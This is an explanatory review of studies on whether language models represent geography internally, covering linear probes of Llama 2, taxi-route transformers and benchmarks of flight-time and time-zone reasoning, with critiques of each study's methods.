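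Text can also contain information about the positions of two places that never appear in the same sentence. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) used word vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise which other words a word tends to appear with. Places further east had vectors more similar to those of British spellings such as "organising", while places further west had vectors more similar to those of American universities such as Purdue. "Dengue" was among the words linked to southern places. The similarity between a single word's vector and those of the place names had a correlation of up to 0.45 with latitude or longitude.

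*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation. How often two months appear together in text depends only on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers prove that regularities like this arrange word vectors in orderly shapes, such as a circle of months. They use the same theory to explain why simple methods can read cities' coordinates from a model's representations. The circle persists even without the sentences that mention two months together. The researchers attribute this to a hidden variable that affects the statistics of many words at once, which for months would be the time of year.

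### "Near", "close to" and "and"

If a model has learned where cities are, the word "near" should change which cities it names. Bhandari and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-13B and the 93 American cities from their distance experiment. The model completed phrases such as "Albany, New York is near" and, as a control, "Albany, New York and". For each wording, they used ten prompts per city and generated 50 completions per prompt, for a total of 500 completions per city.

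The researchers then compared how often the model named each city with its distance from the first one. They also counted how often the two cities shared a sentence in CC100, a collection of web text that resembles LLaMA's training data. The results are rank correlations, which compare two orderings and run from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical):

| How often the model named a city, compared with | "near" | "close to" | "far from" | "and" |
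|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its distance from the first city | −0.33 | −0.32 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Sentences it shares with the first city | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Its own frequency in web text | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

LLaMA-13B named closer cities more often after "near" and "close to", and the link with distance was almost three times as strong as after "and". How often two cities appear in the same sentence can't explain much of this. It has a correlation with distance of only −0.20, and controlling for it leaves a correlation between the model's answers and distance of about −0.30 for "near" and −0.07 for "and".

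Bhandari and colleagues conclude that the model has "genuine geospatial awareness", but their control is too weak to support this because it counts every sentence that mentions both cities. Web text contains statements such as "Fort Worth is near Dallas", and a model that had learned many of these would get the same result without a map. A better control would count only sentences that describe one city as near the other.

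Learned phrases also explain the "far from" result better than a map does. A model that could use a map should name distant cities when prompted with "far from", but the correlation with distance was close to zero. The researchers attribute this to the vagueness of "far from". Another possible reason is that people seldom write sentences like "Albany is far from Phoenix".

### How a linear probe works

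A model's answers alone can't settle whether it has a map, so researchers also examine its internal activity. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple formula that reads a quantity such as latitude from the numbers inside a network. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, built theirs as follows:

1. Feed the model a place name, such as "Los Angeles".
2. At the last token of the name, record the activations, the numbers that one layer of the network computes. The smallest Llama 2 model has 4,096 of them per layer and the largest has 8,192.
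3. Repeat this for thousands of places with known coordinates.
4. Find the weights that best turn the activations into latitude, and a second set for longitude. A penalty on large weights makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns.
5. Apply the weights to places that played no part in step 4, and compare the results with the true coordinates.

For latitude, the probe is a weighted sum of the activations a₁, a₂ and so on:

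latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆a₄₀₉₆

The language model doesn't change. The probe has to be simple because a complicated one might work out the geography by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model.

The score is R², the share of the variation in the true coordinates that the probe accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

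A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that always gives the average coordinates has an R² of 0. Even a high R² allows large errors. At 0.91, the average squared error is 9% of the coordinates' variance, so the typical error is √0.09, or 30%, of their spread.

### From a weak signal to a readable map

Early probes recovered little geographic information from language models. Liétard and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, models from 2018 and 2019, on 3,527 cities with more than 100,000 people. They put each city's name into short sentences such as "He lives in X", trained the probes on 80% of the cities and tested them on the rest. The average errors were between about 2,500 and 5,000 km, which is often accurate enough to identify the continent but not the country.

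For comparison, Liétard and colleagues also trained probes on randomly shuffled coordinates. With the true coordinates, the linear probes' errors were 36% lower for GPT-2 and 56% lower for the larger BERT model. They were 50% lower for Word2Vec, a set of word vectors from 2013, which beat all the language models when the researchers used a more complex probe. Running a name through a whole network therefore added little to simple word statistics.

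Gurnee and Tegmark repeated the exercise with much larger models. Their world dataset has 39,585 places, including cities, lakes and buildings, each with a reasonably popular Wikipedia article. They also tested places in the United States and in New York City. These are the R² scores for three sizes of Llama 2:

| Model | World | United States | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
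| Llama-2-13B | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

Probes recovered the coordinates more accurately over the first half of the network's layers, after which accuracy levelled off. A more complex probe raised the 70B model's world score only from 0.91 to 0.93, so a weighted sum could recover most of the information that the probes found. Adding a question about latitude and longitude to the prompt made hardly any difference, which suggests that the model produces this information whenever it processes a place name. Scores for New York were low, probably because many of the places there are obscure schools, bridges and housing blocks.

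### A map or a list of countries?

A probe can score well even if the model has no map, because the probe can learn geography from its own training examples. If the model represents only which country a place is in, the probe can learn the average position of each country and will then put every French town in the middle of France.

Barenholtz calculated that placing every location at the average position of its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any Llama 2 score. High scores on the world dataset could therefore reflect only information about which country each location is in.

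Gurnee and Tegmark recognised this problem and trained probes with one country left out. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true position than it put the place itself. For Llama-2-70B, the average share rose from 7% to 16% when the country was missing from the probe's training data, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probes put the missing countries in roughly the right direction but not the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because the model might instead represent overlapping groups of countries. For example, a probe could place Norway fairly well even if the model represented only that it was Scandinavian.

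Barenholtz then ran the same kind of probe on word vectors, which involve no language model. One set gives each word a fixed vector and averages these over a place's name. Another, Wikipedia2Vec, has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article, so it distinguishes places that share a name. Pythia-2.8B is a small open language model:

| What the probe reads | R², latitude | R², longitude | Median error |
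|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe), averaged over the name | 0.48 | 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Article vectors (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 | 0.90 | 758 km |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on R², but their median error is twice as large. R² depends heavily on the worst errors, so the median better reflects the typical place. R² therefore understates the language models' lead over word statistics. The article vectors also have an advantage, because each one already belongs to the right place, while a language model has to work out which place a name means.

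Llama-2-7B's activations also seem to contain more information about a place's location than its country. The probe was poor at ordering places within a country, with correlations of 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude. But when Barenholtz removed the part of the activations that could be predicted from the country and trained a new probe on the rest, the correlations were about 0.55 and 0.53. The scores of 0.80 to 0.86 for the United States also suggest this, because all those places are in one country, although information about the state would account for part of the result.

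In a harder test, Barenholtz left whole continents out of the probes' training data. Every probe did worse than guessing the average position of the left-out places would have, and Llama-2-7B's median longitude error for the Americas was 152°. This kind of probe could fail even if the model had a good map. Without the Americas, it is trained on hardly any places far west of Greenwich, and a weighted sum can't represent the fact that 179° east and 179° west are neighbours.

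The evidence from Llama 2 therefore fits a blurred map better than a bare list of countries. If a model calculated distances from positions that were each 758 km off, its answers would typically be wrong by about as much, more than twice the distance from London to Paris. The model may have more precise information that a linear probe can't detect.

In *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (November 2026), probes read coordinates more accurately from models that had received location information during additional training than from the untuned versions. Los Angeles was one of the test cities. The probes were not linear, so their scores aren't comparable with Llama 2's.

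### Do models use what a probe can read?

Information can be present in a model without affecting its answers. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the information and check whether the answers change too.

Gurnee and Tegmark switched off individual neurons in Llama-2-7B whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe's. Without one of these neurons, the model was much worse at predicting the word "Europe" after a passage describing Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes. The prediction loss rose by 1.97, so the word's probability fell to about a seventh, assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Switching off another neuron hurt predictions of tropical climate codes most.

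These neurons clearly affect some predictions, but the paper lists only the ten passages where each neuron had the greatest effect, so the average effect could be tiny. A model also doesn't need coordinates to predict that Etna is in Europe.

In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) trained probes to read a city's coordinates from the middle layers of two smaller models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then adjusted the activations in small steps to move the probe's reading towards the city's true location or away from it.

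In their first experiment, the researchers trained a separate program to name a city's country from the model's last layer. The program became more accurate when they moved the location reading towards the city's true location and less accurate when they moved it away, while random changes had no effect. When they gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the program's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, but not by enough to change its answer.

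The second experiment tested GPT-Neo's own predictions. The model had to continue a sentence that named a city and ended "is located in the country of":

| Change to the activations | Correct country | Correct country among the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | +0.18 percentage points | +0.35 percentage points |
| Away from the true location | −50 percentage points | −70 percentage points |

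The improvement is real, since it recurred in 100 repetitions, but it amounts to fewer than two extra correct answers per thousand. GPT-Neo must have started with only about half its answers correct, because accuracy fell by 50 points to nearly zero. This makes Chen and colleagues' suggestion that the model was already close to its best performance unlikely. If the model relied on the location that the probe reads, correcting that location should have fixed many of its wrong answers.

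The large losses are also weaker evidence than they appear. Pushing activations far from their normal values can damage a network regardless of what those activations represent, and the paper reports no comparison with random changes of the same size for this experiment. With a squared-error probe, the steps also grow as the prediction moves away from the true value and shrink as it moves towards it.

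Chen and colleagues' results support the claim that the location readable from a model's activations has some influence on which country the model names. Their conclusion that language models learn and use an internal model of space goes further than these results. Neither they nor Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the readable location influences the distances or directions a model states.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) also combines probes with interventions, and it too reports evidence of a linear representation of space. It studies the positions of objects in invented scenes that the model reads in the prompt, rather than cities the model learned about in training.

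### Models that learn only geometry

Real text mixes geography with everything else, so it is hard to tell where a model's map comes from. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, avoided this problem by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities. Each city has a code instead of a name. The training example "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769" gives the distance between two cities. The models never see coordinates, so they can infer the cities' positions only from the answers.

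Park trained separate models on each of seven types of question: distances, angles, compass directions, the areas of triangles, perimeters, whether a city lies inside a shape, and whether two lines cross. Park then plotted the main patterns in the models' activations, and their shape depended on the task. Angle questions produced a flat sheet, compass questions produced separate clusters, and distance questions produced thread-like strands. Linear probes could still recover the cities' coordinates for most tasks.

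A model trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in a recognisable world map, which was visible even without a probe. Models trained on two or three tasks resembled one another more than single-task models did, even when they had no task in common. Models could not learn to answer questions about crossing lines when trained on that task alone, but they could when trained on any other task as well, perhaps because the other task provided usable positions.

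Park then trained the seven-task model further on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. This training used mostly one type of question, and Park tested the model on the others. Training mostly on angles let the model use the new cities in all the tasks to a significant degree, while training mostly on distances let it use them only for distances.

Distance questions also did harm when combined with another task. When the model learned about Atlantis through two tasks, it usually did at least as well as with the better one alone, unless one of them was distance. In those cases, probes trained on the other cities misplaced Atlantis by almost ten times as much. A model that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it as well as any other city, so the mid-ocean location wasn't the cause.

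So a model can give correct distances for a place without connecting that place to the map it uses for other questions. Park doesn't know why distance has this effect and warns that the results may not extend to large models trained on natural text. If they do, training a language model on a table of distances for a new airport wouldn't necessarily help it give directions from there.

### The dispute over a map of Manhattan

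Researchers have reached opposite conclusions on the same question about models trained on taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes between places on a street network of 4,580 intersections. They trained models to predict the next turn, such as "N" or "SW", from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with some random variation, and one from random walks through the streets.

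Nearly 100% of the turns predicted by all three models were legal, and the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But a legal turn is weak evidence of a map, because many intersections allow the same turns. Vafa and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, which they call compression. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both, and a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for each.

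The models often failed this test. They also struggled when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of their turns with the legal turn they ranked lowest. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes, it contained streets with impossible directions that would need flyovers. Adding random mistakes to correct routes at the model's error rate produced a much more accurate map, so the model's errors weren't just random. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true street map.

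Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same models and found a faithful map in the one trained on random walks. The table combines results from both studies:

| | Shortest routes | Varied shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training routes | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Compression score in 2024 (perfect = 1) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
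| Valid routes with 75% of turns forced | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| Intersections that can be read from the activations at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Streets that a probe recovers | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that the two models trained on shortest routes have poor maps. They disagree about the random-walk model, which has an accurate internal map but sometimes produces routes that don't fit that map.

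Beckmann and colleagues also showed that this model uses its map. While the model was processing a route, they removed the activity pattern for the taxi's current intersection and added the pattern for another one. In 93% of 200 cases, the model's next turn was correct for the new intersection, compared with 8% when they used patterns for random intersections. This is much stronger evidence than the Tokyo experiment, in which the final answer stayed the same.

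A second pattern indicates the direction of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors to the model losing track of the taxi's position. The model has to store patterns for more than 4,500 intersections in 1,600 numbers per layer, so the patterns overlap. On unusual routes, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the pattern for a different one can dominate. The 2024 tests produced many such routes, and their typical trip was 32 turns from start to destination, compared with 9 in training.

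Many of these mix-ups are harmless because intersections that allow the same turns have similar patterns. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model of 4 × 4 grids similarly groups positions by their possible moves.

This account also challenges the compression test. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that led to the same intersection. The model's activations showed the correct intersection in every case, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures seem to arise later, as the continuation leads to situations unfamiliar to the model.

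Losing track of its position probably explains only part of the model's errors. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63% to 72%. The compression score improved from 0.52 to 0.69 but remained well below 1. Either the repair was incomplete or the model has other faults.

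### From streets to world cities

A language model learns about cities from much sparser and less direct data than the random-walk model had. The random-walk model was trained on 4.7 billion tokens of routes, about a million for each intersection, and every turn depended directly on the street layout. A small town may appear in only a few web pages, most of them with no information about its position. An accurate map of Manhattan in the random-walk model therefore doesn't imply that a language model has an equally accurate map of the world.

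The effect of the training data may carry over more easily to language models. The model trained on shortest routes navigated well but had a poor map, while the one trained on random walks had a good map, although it was also trained on far more data. Similarly, a language model that has memorised the distances on popular routes may still have a poor map of the cities.

The intersection-swapping experiment also suggests a direct test for cities. Researchers could ask a language model for the distance from Tokyo to Dubai, but replace its internal pattern for Tokyo's location with the one for Buenos Aires and change nothing else. If the model calculates distances from an internal map, its answer should move from about 8,000 km towards 13,700 km. If it recalls a distance associated with the two city names, its answer should stay at about 8,000 km.

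## Do language models allow realistic times for flights?

In the main published test of flight times, models from 2023 to early 2025 often allowed far too little time for a flight, or several days too much. Between 48% and 100% of their itineraries contained at least one timing error, depending on the model and the length of the trip. These rates are rough because the paper is inconsistent about how much time for a flight counted as correct. Some errors may also come from time zones rather than poor knowledge of flights.

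### How the test worked

Gadbail and colleagues asked three models to schedule air trips through four, five or six cities. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's LLaMA2-7B and an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash that reasons before it answers. The prompt gave the cities with their IATA codes and asked for an arrival and a departure time at each one, all in UTC. It also set these conditions:

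- The traveller must stay more than two days in each city.
- The time between leaving one city and arriving in the next must equal the shortest realistic flight time plus one hour for airport procedures.
- The reply must contain only the schedule, in a fixed data format.

In the last condition, the models could not show their working, which may have helped Gemini 2.0, the only one of the three built to reason before it answers.

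One version of the prompt fixed the order of the cities, while another let the model choose a route from a list. The paper doesn't state which version produced the results. If the models chose their own routes, some may have had easier flights to schedule than others.

A program called Iti-Validator then compared each schedule with flight durations from AeroDataBox, a commercial flight-data service. It applied four rules:

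1. The traveller can't be in two places at once.
2. Each leg must last at least the minimum travel time, which is based on the AeroDataBox duration.
3. No leg may last more than twice that minimum.
4. Each stay must last at least two days.

The researchers collected 100 itineraries for each model and trip length:

| Model | Cities | Legs | Invalid legs | Invalid itineraries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
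| Gemini 2.0 | 4 | 3 | 21.00% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 5 | 4 | 27.75% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 6 | 5 | 29.60% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 3 | 78.00% | 97% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 4 | 82.00% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 5 | 78.00% | 99% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 4 | 3 | 92.33% | 100% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 5 | 4 | 93.69% | 100% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 6 | 5 | 91.60% | 100% |

The paper also reports an average number of issues per itinerary, which it describes in one place as covering both legs and stays. But each average equals the share of invalid legs multiplied by the number of legs, so the averages can't include short stays as separate issues. It is unclear whether a short stay alone made an itinerary invalid.

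It is also unclear how Gadbail and colleagues handled missing data. They left out flight durations that AeroDataBox couldn't supply, yet almost all the percentages correspond to whole numbers of legs out of the full set. For example, 21% of Gemini 2.0's 300 legs is exactly 63. Perhaps no durations were missing, or perhaps the program counted legs without a duration as valid, in which case the true error rates would be higher.

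### Impossible flights and gaps of several days

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 commonly allowed too little time for long flights. LLaMA2-7B tended to allow too much, and every one of its itineraries had at least one leg over the maximum. Four examples from the paper show how large the errors could be. The last column subtracts the hour that the prompt reserved for airport procedures:

| Leg | Time allowed | Distance | Implied speed | Implied speed without the airport hour |
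|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo–Dubai (GPT-4o-mini) | 8 h | 7,979 km | 997 km/h | 1,140 km/h |
| Sydney–Frankfurt (model not named) | 12 h | 16,500 km | 1,375 km/h | 1,500 km/h |
| Frankfurt–Cairo (same itinerary) | 104 h | 2,920 km | 28 km/h | 28 km/h |
| Paris–Tokyo (LLaMA2-7B) | 5 days | 9,700 km | 81 km/h | 82 km/h |

The first two flights are unrealistically fast even with the airport hour included. The other two are possible with a long stopover, but no ordinary connection takes four days.

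The validator counts allowing too little time and allowing too much as equal errors, but only too little time can make a trip impossible. Nobody can fly from Sydney to Frankfurt in 12 hours, while a traveller with five days to get from Paris to Tokyo can take a normal flight and arrive early. LLaMA2-7B's 100% failure rate therefore doesn't prove that its schedules were less usable than GPT-4o-mini's.

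LLaMA2-7B may have mixed up travel time and time in the city. The prompt includes a warning not to add the two-day stay to the travel time, presumably because models had made this mistake. Mistakes with the stays themselves were less common. In one case, Gemini 2.0 had the traveller leave Dubai after 41.5 hours instead of 48.

In an earlier experiment, Roberts and colleagues reversed the question by giving GPT-4 the flight time and asking for the destination. For a flight of about eight hours west from Paris, GPT-4 suggested New York. The distance is about 5,830 km, so the implied speed is a realistic 730 km/h.

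GPT-4 did worse on a longer and less familiar route. In a journey with many stops, it gave Dubai as the destination of a 10.5-hour flight west from Sydney. The two cities are about 12,050 km apart, so the plane would have to average about 1,150 km/h against the prevailing wind. An airliner covers only about 9,000 km in that time in still air. The prompt said that the destination was a famous airport, which may have led GPT-4 to choose Dubai.

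### How much time did the validator require?

The prompt and the validator may have used different standards. The prompt specifies the flight time plus exactly one hour, but Gadbail and colleagues state that they added four hours to each AeroDataBox duration to get the minimum. For a ten-hour flight, a model that followed the prompt would allow 11 hours, but the validator would reject any answer under 14.

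However, the paper's own examples suggest a smaller buffer. GPT-4o-mini's 8 hours for Tokyo–Dubai was "too short by about 3 hours", so the minimum was about 11 hours. The sample itinerary gives minimums for two more legs. The estimates below assume a cruising speed of 900 km/h and half an hour for climb and descent:

| Leg | Minimum according to the paper | Estimated flight time | With 1 h added | With 4 h added |
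|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo–Dubai | about 11 h | 9 h 22 min | 10 h 22 min | 13 h 22 min |
| Frankfurt–Cairo | about 5 h | 3 h 45 min | 4 h 45 min | 7 h 45 min |
| Sydney–Frankfurt | about 21 h | 18 h 50 min | 19 h 50 min | 22 h 50 min |

Tokyo–Dubai and Frankfurt–Cairo clearly fit a one-hour buffer better than a four-hour one. If the 5-hour minimum for Frankfurt–Cairo included a four-hour buffer, the flight itself would take one hour, which would require a speed of more than 2,900 km/h. Sydney–Frankfurt lies between the two estimates, so it doesn't show which buffer is right.

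Gemini 2.0's results also make a four-hour buffer less likely. On four-city trips, 79% of its legs passed. If the buffer were four hours, Gemini 2.0 would have had to allow at least three hours more than the prompt asked for on each of those legs.

This evidence is indirect, because the sample itinerary may not be actual output from the program. Gadbail and colleagues describe its comments as illustrative, and the repaired version doesn't follow their stated method. That method shortens an overlong leg to twice the minimum time, but the example shortens the Frankfurt–Cairo leg to the minimum itself, 5 hours.

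The paper alone therefore can't show which buffer produced the published error rates. The code the researchers link to should show it, if it is the version they used for the experiment. If the buffer was four hours, many of the legs counted as invalid may have followed the prompt's instructions.

Even with a one-hour buffer, the test would be stricter than it looks, because the prompt asks for the minimum time and a model that follows it aims for the lowest time the validator accepts. If the minimum is 11 hours, an answer of 10 h 55 min fails just as an answer of 2 hours does. A model that was right on average, with small errors in both directions, would fail on about half its legs. Allowing answers up to 10% below the minimum would fix this, as would reporting how many hours short each leg was.

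The reference durations may have been calculated rather than taken from a timetable. API Evangelist's *AeroDataBox*, a third-party catalogue entry, lists a data record for the distance and time between two airports and a setting for a flight-time model, which suggests that AeroDataBox can calculate durations. The Sydney–Frankfurt example also suggests calculation, because no airline flew that route nonstop in 2025.

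A calculated duration may be the same in both directions, but real flight times differ because of the wind. Emirates schedules 9 h 25 min for the winter flight from Dubai to Tokyo, so the correct answer to the prompt would be 10 h 25 min. The validator would reject that answer if it required about 11 hours in both directions.

### Why longer trips fail more often

An itinerary is invalid if any of its legs is invalid, so a longer trip has more chances to fail. If each leg has the same probability p of being invalid, and an error on one leg doesn't affect the others, the probability that a trip with n legs contains at least one error is:

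P(invalid trip) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Gemini 2.0's three-leg trips, p is 0.21, so the formula gives 1 − 0.79³ = 0.51. The observed rate was 48%. The table repeats the calculation for longer trips, first with the error rate observed at each length and then with the rate held at 21%:

| Legs | Invalid legs | Predicted invalid trips | Predicted if 21% of legs were invalid | Observed invalid trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
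| 3 | 21.00% | 51% | 51% | 48% |
| 4 | 27.75% | 73% | 61% | 68% |
| 5 | 29.60% | 83% | 69% | 76% |

Gemini 2.0's share of invalid trips was 28 percentage points higher for five-leg trips than for three-leg trips. If the model had been just as accurate on each leg, the extra legs would still have added about 18 points. The rest reflects a higher error rate per leg. That increase is probably too large to be chance, but the longer trips may have included harder flights.

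The observed rates are slightly lower than the formula predicts at all three lengths. This would happen if errors tended to cluster, with several in one itinerary and none in another. With only 100 itineraries per length, differences of three to seven points could also be due to chance.

Gadbail and colleagues report that errors clearly increased with trip length for all the models, but only Gemini 2.0's did. GPT-4o-mini's share of invalid legs was 78% on both the shortest and the longest trips, and LLaMA2-7B's fell slightly. Nearly all of these two models' itineraries were already invalid at four cities, so there was hardly any room for an increase.

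### Repairing the schedules

Iti-Validator can also repair a schedule. If a leg is too short, the program moves the arrival later:

new arrival = departure + minimum travel time

It moves the arrival earlier if a leg is too long, extends stays of less than two days, and shifts later parts of the trip if they overlap. Then it checks the whole schedule again. One pass of repairs fixed every itinerary in the tests.

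This 100% success rate follows from the design, because the program checks its repairs against the same rules it used to make them. The rules don't test whether a traveller could book the trip. They ignore departure times, and they can't stop a model from inventing a route, as one did with a direct flight from Surat in India to Doha. One version of the prompt sets a range of travel dates, but no rule checks whether a repaired trip still fits it.

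A repair can also change the trip in ways the traveller may not want. In the sample itinerary, the arrival in Cairo moves three days earlier but the departure doesn't change, so the stay grows from 49 to 121 hours. A travel agent might have moved the rest of the trip earlier too.

The researchers also let the models correct their own four-city itineraries. They told a model what was wrong, for example that a flight needed at least a certain number of hours, and asked for a new schedule up to three times. Many itineraries were still invalid after the last attempt because the models fixed some problems but left or introduced others. The paper gives no numbers for this experiment.

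This is difficult partly because one correction can affect everything after it. If a flight arrives nine hours later, the model may have to move every later arrival and departure. A program does this by simple addition, while a model has to rewrite each date and time correctly.

The prompts may have made the task harder still. In the code printed in the paper, the feedback comes before the original prompt, which repeats the instruction to allow the flight time plus one hour. If the validator required four extra hours, the models received two incompatible instructions. The printed code also doesn't include the previous itinerary, so the models may have had to start again without the text they were meant to correct.

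The retry message for itineraries with too few stops also contradicted the prompt. It included a sample schedule with four hours in London and 18 hours in Paris, although the prompt requires more than two days in each city. The failed corrections are therefore weak evidence that models can't revise a schedule given clear and consistent feedback.

### Wrong flight time or wrong clock?

The two impossible flights look realistic if the models wrote local times instead of UTC. In the sample itinerary, the traveller leaves Sydney at 06:00 and reaches Frankfurt at 18:00 on the same day. Frankfurt is eight hours behind Sydney in June, so the journey would take 20 hours if these are local times. This is close to the estimate above of 19 h 50 min, which includes one hour for the airport.

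The Tokyo–Dubai leg fits as well. Dubai is five hours behind Tokyo, so an 8-hour gap between local times means 13 hours of travel. Emirates' winter flight takes 12 h 10 min, or 13 h 10 min with the airport hour. GPT-4o-mini may have known roughly how long the flight takes but failed to convert the times.

Two examples can't establish this, and another leg of the sample itinerary doesn't fit. The itinerary allows nine hours from Cairo to Casablanca, a flight of about five hours. Casablanca is two hours behind Cairo in June, so if the times were local, the leg would take 11 hours, which is even less realistic.

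Comparing flights in opposite directions would help identify the cause. If a model writes local times, westbound flights will appear too short and eastbound flights too long. If it underestimates flight times, both will appear too short. Gadbail and colleagues don't report errors by direction, but a tester could calculate them from the original schedules.

### Calculating the time in another city

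To work out a local arrival time, a model has to add the flight duration and then adjust for the time difference. Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025), in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, tested these two steps separately and together. They used 289 cities in 37 time zones and eight open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. Every question gave the date and time in one city, and these were the main tasks:

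| Question | What it requires | Llama3-70B's score |
|---|---|---|
| What time will it be here in a given number of hours? | Addition | Almost 100% |
| What time is it now in another city? | Time difference | 56.1% |
| What time will it be in another city in a given number of hours? | Both | 33.4% |

Llama3-70B, a Meta model from 2024, had the best results. Qwen2-72B, an Alibaba model of similar size, scored only 18.0% on the second task and 9.4% on the third. The paper's introduction gives the best score on the third task as 25.4% instead of 33.4% and does not explain the difference.

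The third task is the same calculation as finding when a flight lands. Llama3-70B could add hours almost perfectly, so it should have scored close to 56% if combining the steps had caused no extra errors. It scored only 33.4%, which suggests that combining them did cause errors. An answer counted only if the model gave it for at least two of three prompt wordings, one of which asked for a short answer without an explanation. The model might do better when a user lets it explain its steps.

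When Holtermann and colleagues asked directly about time zones, the models generally answered correctly, so missing knowledge wasn't the main problem. Adding the time zones to the question improved the results, but mostly for cities whose zones the models could already identify.

Llama3-70B did best on questions about African cities and well on South American ones, but much worse on North America and Oceania. This is almost the opposite of the pattern for naming cities from coordinates. Daylight saving time may be part of the reason, since most African countries keep the same time all year, while most of the United States and Canada change their clocks twice a year.

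### Clock changes and the date line

Daylight saving time complicates flight schedules because countries change their clocks on different dates. New York is normally five hours behind London, but in 2026 it was four hours behind for three weeks in March and one week in autumn. A model that always used a five-hour difference would give the wrong arrival time in those weeks, even with the exact flight duration.

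*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) tests such cases along with other calendar problems, including the international date line and time zones like Nepal's, which is 5 h 45 min ahead of UTC. The answer must match the correct one exactly. These are the results for four of the seven models on 500 questions written to resemble everyday requests:

| Model | Basic prompt | Prompt with format and time rules |
|---|---|---|
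| GPT-5-nano | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8% | 63.0% |
| Phi-4 | 28.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2% | 13.2% |

Some of the low scores are partly due to formatting errors rather than wrong calculations. Only 54% of Phi-4's answers were in an acceptable format with the basic prompt, compared with all of them with the longer prompt. Its score rose by 17 points with the longer prompt, but more than half of its answers were still wrong.

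Examples helped some models much more than rules did. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 10.2% to 51.8% when the prompt included eight solved questions of the same type. Additional training worked well only on questions similar to the training data. The trained models scored 75–87% on computer-generated questions but only 37–45% on the everyday ones.

All of these models are small. GPT-5-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite are the cheapest versions in their families, so larger models may do considerably better. The benchmark also includes tasks unrelated to flights, such as counting business days, so its overall scores don't measure the share of arrival times that a model gets right.

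Roberts and colleagues had already tried a longer journey with GPT-4 in 2023. They asked it for the local time of each landing by a private jet that leaves Sydney at 10:00 on 5 November 2023 and flies to Dhaka, Cape Town, Norilsk, Vancouver and back to Sydney without spending any time on the ground. They reported, without giving a score, that GPT-4 could keep track of the time zones and estimate the arrival times, but struggled with daylight saving time unless the prompt specified it precisely.

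The date makes this example difficult, because Sydney was already on summer time and Vancouver's clocks went back that day. The time zones along the way don't affect the return time, though, because the journey starts and ends in Sydney. The return time depends only on the total flying time, which is about 59 hours in still air for a route of roughly 50,900 km, so the jet should land in Sydney at around 21:00 on 7 November. A model could get that time right and still be an hour off in Vancouver, so a tester should check the time at every stop.

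### Tests of newer models

Researchers don't appear to have published a comparable test of flight durations on models from 2026, so the error rates for Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMA2-7B don't describe current models. The strongest models of January 2026 could calculate distances from coordinates almost perfectly. They should therefore be able to avoid flight times that imply speeds of 1,500 km/h if they check their answers, but they may not check unless asked.

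*Pre-Flight* (2026) tests language models on 300 questions about aviation operations. The best of the 44 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored 82.7%, compared with an informal estimate of about 95% for experts. A model could know operating procedures well and still be poor at estimating flight times.

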